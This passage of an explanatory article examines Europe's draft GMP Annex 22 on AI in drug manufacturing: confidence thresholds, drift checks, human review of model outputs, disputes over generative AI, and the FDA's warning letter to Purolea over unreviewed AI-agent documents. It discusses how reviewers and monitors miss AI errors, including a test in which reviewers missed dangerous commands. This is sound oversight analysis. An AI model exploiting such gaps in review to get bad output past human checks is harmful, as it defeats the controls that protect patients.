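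Drapeau describes this as a threshold that forces an undecided result, but the draft only requires the factory to consider that outcome, and it gives no figure for "very low". The logging clause applies only to testing. Another clause requires regular monitoring of the model's performance in operation, but it doesn't require the factory to keep each score. A factory that wants to check calibration later should log the scores in production too.

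### Accept, reject or undecided

Suppose a camera inspects tablets for cracks and chips, and a model estimates the probability that each tablet is sound. If the model must be at least 90% confident to accept or reject a tablet, it accepts one that is 97% likely to be sound and rejects one that is 95% likely to be defective. A tablet that is 60% likely to be sound goes to a human inspector. With a 99% threshold, all three would go to the inspector.

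The table shows invented results for three settings. In the first, the model always chooses the more likely answer. The inspector takes six seconds per tablet.

| Confidence required | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Defective tablets accepted | Sound tablets rejected | Inspector's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,400 | 600 | 0 | 170 | 70 | None |
| 90% | 99,000 | 400 | 600 | 70 | 10 | 1 hour |
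| 99% | 97,000 | 250 | 2,750 | 10 | 2 | 4 hours 35 minutes |

If the inspector were perfect, the 99% threshold would stop 60 more defective tablets than the 90% threshold. The undecided pile contains 240 defective tablets at 90% and 442 at 99%. If the inspector misses a fifth of them, a total of 118 defective tablets get through at 90% and 98 at 99%, so the extra three and a half hours of work stop 20 more. If the longer shift at 99% also tires the inspector, so that he or she misses a quarter, about 121 get through, and the factory would have done better with the 90% threshold.

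The factory could instead throw away every undecided tablet. At 99%, that would waste 2,308 sound ones. If each tablet costs 5 cents to make, the factory would lose about 115 euros. An inspector paid 40 euros an hour would cost about 183 euros and let some defects through. Inspection is worth the money if each tablet costs 20 euros, because throwing the sound ones away would then lose more than 46,000 euros.

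Under the draft, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, which gives some help in choosing between these settings. Suppose people used to inspect every tablet and missed 15% of the defective ones, or 105 in a batch like this. If the factory judges the model and the inspector together, the 90% threshold fails with 118 misses and the 99% threshold passes with 98, as long as the inspector stays alert. This is the closest the draft comes to a method for setting a threshold, but it depends on knowing how well people did the job before, and Drapeau thinks most companies have never measured that.

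The draft also asks factories to divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, such as types of defect or pieces of equipment, and to test enough examples of each. Otherwise, a good overall result could hide poor results in one group, as with the delicate paint.

### When the tablets start to look different

The test results apply only while the tablets and camera images resemble those in the test. The draft therefore requires regular checks, using defined measures of drift, that the inputs are still within the range the factory described beforehand. It gives a change in lighting as an example of what could affect performance.

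In the tablet example, the factory could track the average brightness of the images and the share of undecided tablets. If a new lamp pushes that share from 0.6% to 3% of a batch, someone should check the camera before the inspector works through 3,000 tablets. The undecided share is not enough by itself, because a model can be confident about images unlike any in its tests, so the factory also needs a check like brightness that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

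The test data also needs protection. People who develop the model should never have had access to test data drawn from the same pool as the training data, and an audit trail should record every access or change to the test data. Otherwise, a developer could tune the model to the test tablets, and its score would be a poor predictor of how it performs on the next batch.

### Testing the model or monitoring the reviewer

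Some models only advise a person, who then decides. If a factory tests such a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision, the draft requires the factory to include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. The factory must also monitor the person's training and consistency, like any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, this may mean reviewing or testing every output.

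Reviewing each output may not be enough, as a case described by the consultant Sachin Bhandari shows. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, he writes about a client whose AI tool classified deviations, which are departures from the approved way of working. The tool read a description of the incident, asked a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable.

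A later review compared several months of results by site. At one site, the model had rated every deviation low or medium risk, though some should have been high. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the model rated the incident low or, at most, medium. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

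The account comes from one consultant, describes an unnamed client and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. A reviewer who sees one medium-risk incident has no reason to object, because the pattern appears only across many incidents. A drift check could have found it sooner, since reports from a packaging site use different words. An "undecided" result would have helped only if the model had assigned low confidence to unfamiliar text.

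The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), a professional association, objects to the clause on human review for a related reason. It calls the clause too prescriptive and argues that experts could review only the unusual results that automated monitoring flags. Reviewers missed many dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so reviewing everything could give false reassurance. But automated monitoring has to look for the right pattern, and in Bhandari's case it would have had to compare sites. A factory could combine automated monitoring with human review by letting software track trends while a person reviews the flagged cases and a random sample.

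### The dispute over generative AI

The draft gives little explanation for excluding language models beyond the requirement that identical inputs produce identical outputs. That requirement makes a test easier to interpret, since a model that classified an image of a tablet correctly yesterday will classify the same image correctly today. But a deterministic model can also repeat its errors, so if it accepts a cracked tablet from one image, it will accept it from that image every time.

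Drapeau, a consultant to drug companies, gives more specific reasons why language models fit the draft badly:

- A factory cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data if it can't inspect that data.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The probability of the words is not the probability that the statement is true.
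- If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may change it without the factory noticing.

Running a fixed copy of the model on site would solve the last problem but not the others.

ISPE wants the annex to allow generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical uses, if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It says excluding them would restrict innovation. It also objects to sorting all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees. Another complaint is that the draft does not define "direct impact". Without a definition, cautious companies might treat almost everything as critical.

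The complaint about definitions is well founded, because two companies could classify the same tool differently. For example, a language model that summarises old deviation reports for an investigator has no obvious direct impact, but if it leaves out the one relevant report, the investigator may release a bad batch.

ISPE's proposed measures are less convincing. One is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. An answer given a 90% probability of being correct scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. This works when each answer is clearly right or wrong, but a four-page investigation report can be right in some places and wrong in others. ISPE also suggests measuring relevance and coherence, but a false report can be relevant and coherent.

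Drapeau models his own solution on how drug companies handle variation between people. They don't expect two operators to behave identically, so they train them, test them and make a named person responsible. He would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one defined task, and repeat the assessment when any of these changed. The test would use known failures, such as a made-up reference in a report, to check whether the reviewer notices them, which a signature alone can't show. This method resembles mixing known bad requests into a supervisor's queue. However, Drapeau sells advice on workforce qualification, and he concedes that reviewers must catch errors they may be unable to see.

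The consultation drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing reports that one of the main themes was to judge uses by risk instead of banning particular technologies. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafting group would consider this change. The annex's rules would then depend on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how the company reduces the risk, instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

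EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the experts' contributions in private on the second. According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data, how a system should escalate when a guardrail fails or detects uncertainty, and how much human oversight is still necessary. It also asked whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of the safeguards.

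All the topic leads listed in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) came from industry or professional associations. That made sense for collecting practical experience, but these associations also represent people who want to use the technology. The evidence EMA asked for, such as stress tests and failure analyses, would be more useful to the drafting group than the associations' opinions.

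On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft, so the exclusion remained the published position. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. In February, EMA expected publication by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. Drapeau reads the workshop as a sign that the regulators may relax the exclusion, though EMA has not announced that.

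### The Purolea warning letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already objected to one company's use of AI agents under rules that do not mention AI. The FDA inspected Purolea, a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025 and issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April. Purolea made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes.

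The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the instructions for making and checking each batch. The FDA found the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality.

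Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which is evidence that a production process reliably gives the intended result. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because it never appeared in the AI agent's output.

The other violations were at least as serious. The inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened directly from the production area to the outside. The company released batches without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. The quality unit did not make sure that staff reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but some unexpired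 products were still on the market.

*Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* describes the warning letter as the FDA's first about AI, but NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth to mention AI.

### What a reviewer would have had to notice

The missing process validation is the most useful part of the case for anyone designing a review. A person who checks an agent's documents line by line may find a wrong temperature or dose, but a requirement that the agent left out doesn't appear on any page. To notice it, the reviewer has to know the rules or work from a list that did not come from the agent. The software that Wang and colleagues tested had the same kind of gap when it accepted a plate with the wrong channel width. The quality unit could use a similar remedy and check the documents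 against a list of everything the regulations require.

A signature would therefore have achieved little if the signer knew no more than Purolea did. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, the FDA requires an authorised member of its quality unit to review and clear any AI output. The letter does not show how well such a review would work, because Purolea had not done one.

The letter also doesn't show that AI caused the company's problems. The insects in the building were unrelated to the agents, and a company that skips basic tests might have written poor procedures without AI. The FDA doesn't quote a specific error in the agents' documents, and the tool's name is blacked out. The only evidence of what the agent did or did not tell the company is the company's own account.

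The agents controlled no equipment, so the case provides no evidence about setpoint limits, sensor checks or confidence thresholds. Their documents could still affect the product, because workers follow a master production record when they weigh and mix ingredients. A wrong quantity in that record would affect every batch until someone noticed.

An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the letter does not mean the FDA opposes AI. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, as saying that an expert in the quality unit must clear any output from an agent before anyone acts on it. The article raises the question of whether a more reliable tool would need less review. Without an answer, quality staff have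 a reason to check everything, because they could be held responsible for what they miss.

A small company can have an expert check every specification and procedure, because it might write only a few dozen a year and the expert can spend several hours on each. Checking every result would be unworkable for a camera that inspects 100,000 tablets in a batch. The European draft would let a tested, static model accept most of those tablets by itself. The FDA's letter concerns one company's documents, so it is unclear from the letter whether the agency would agree.
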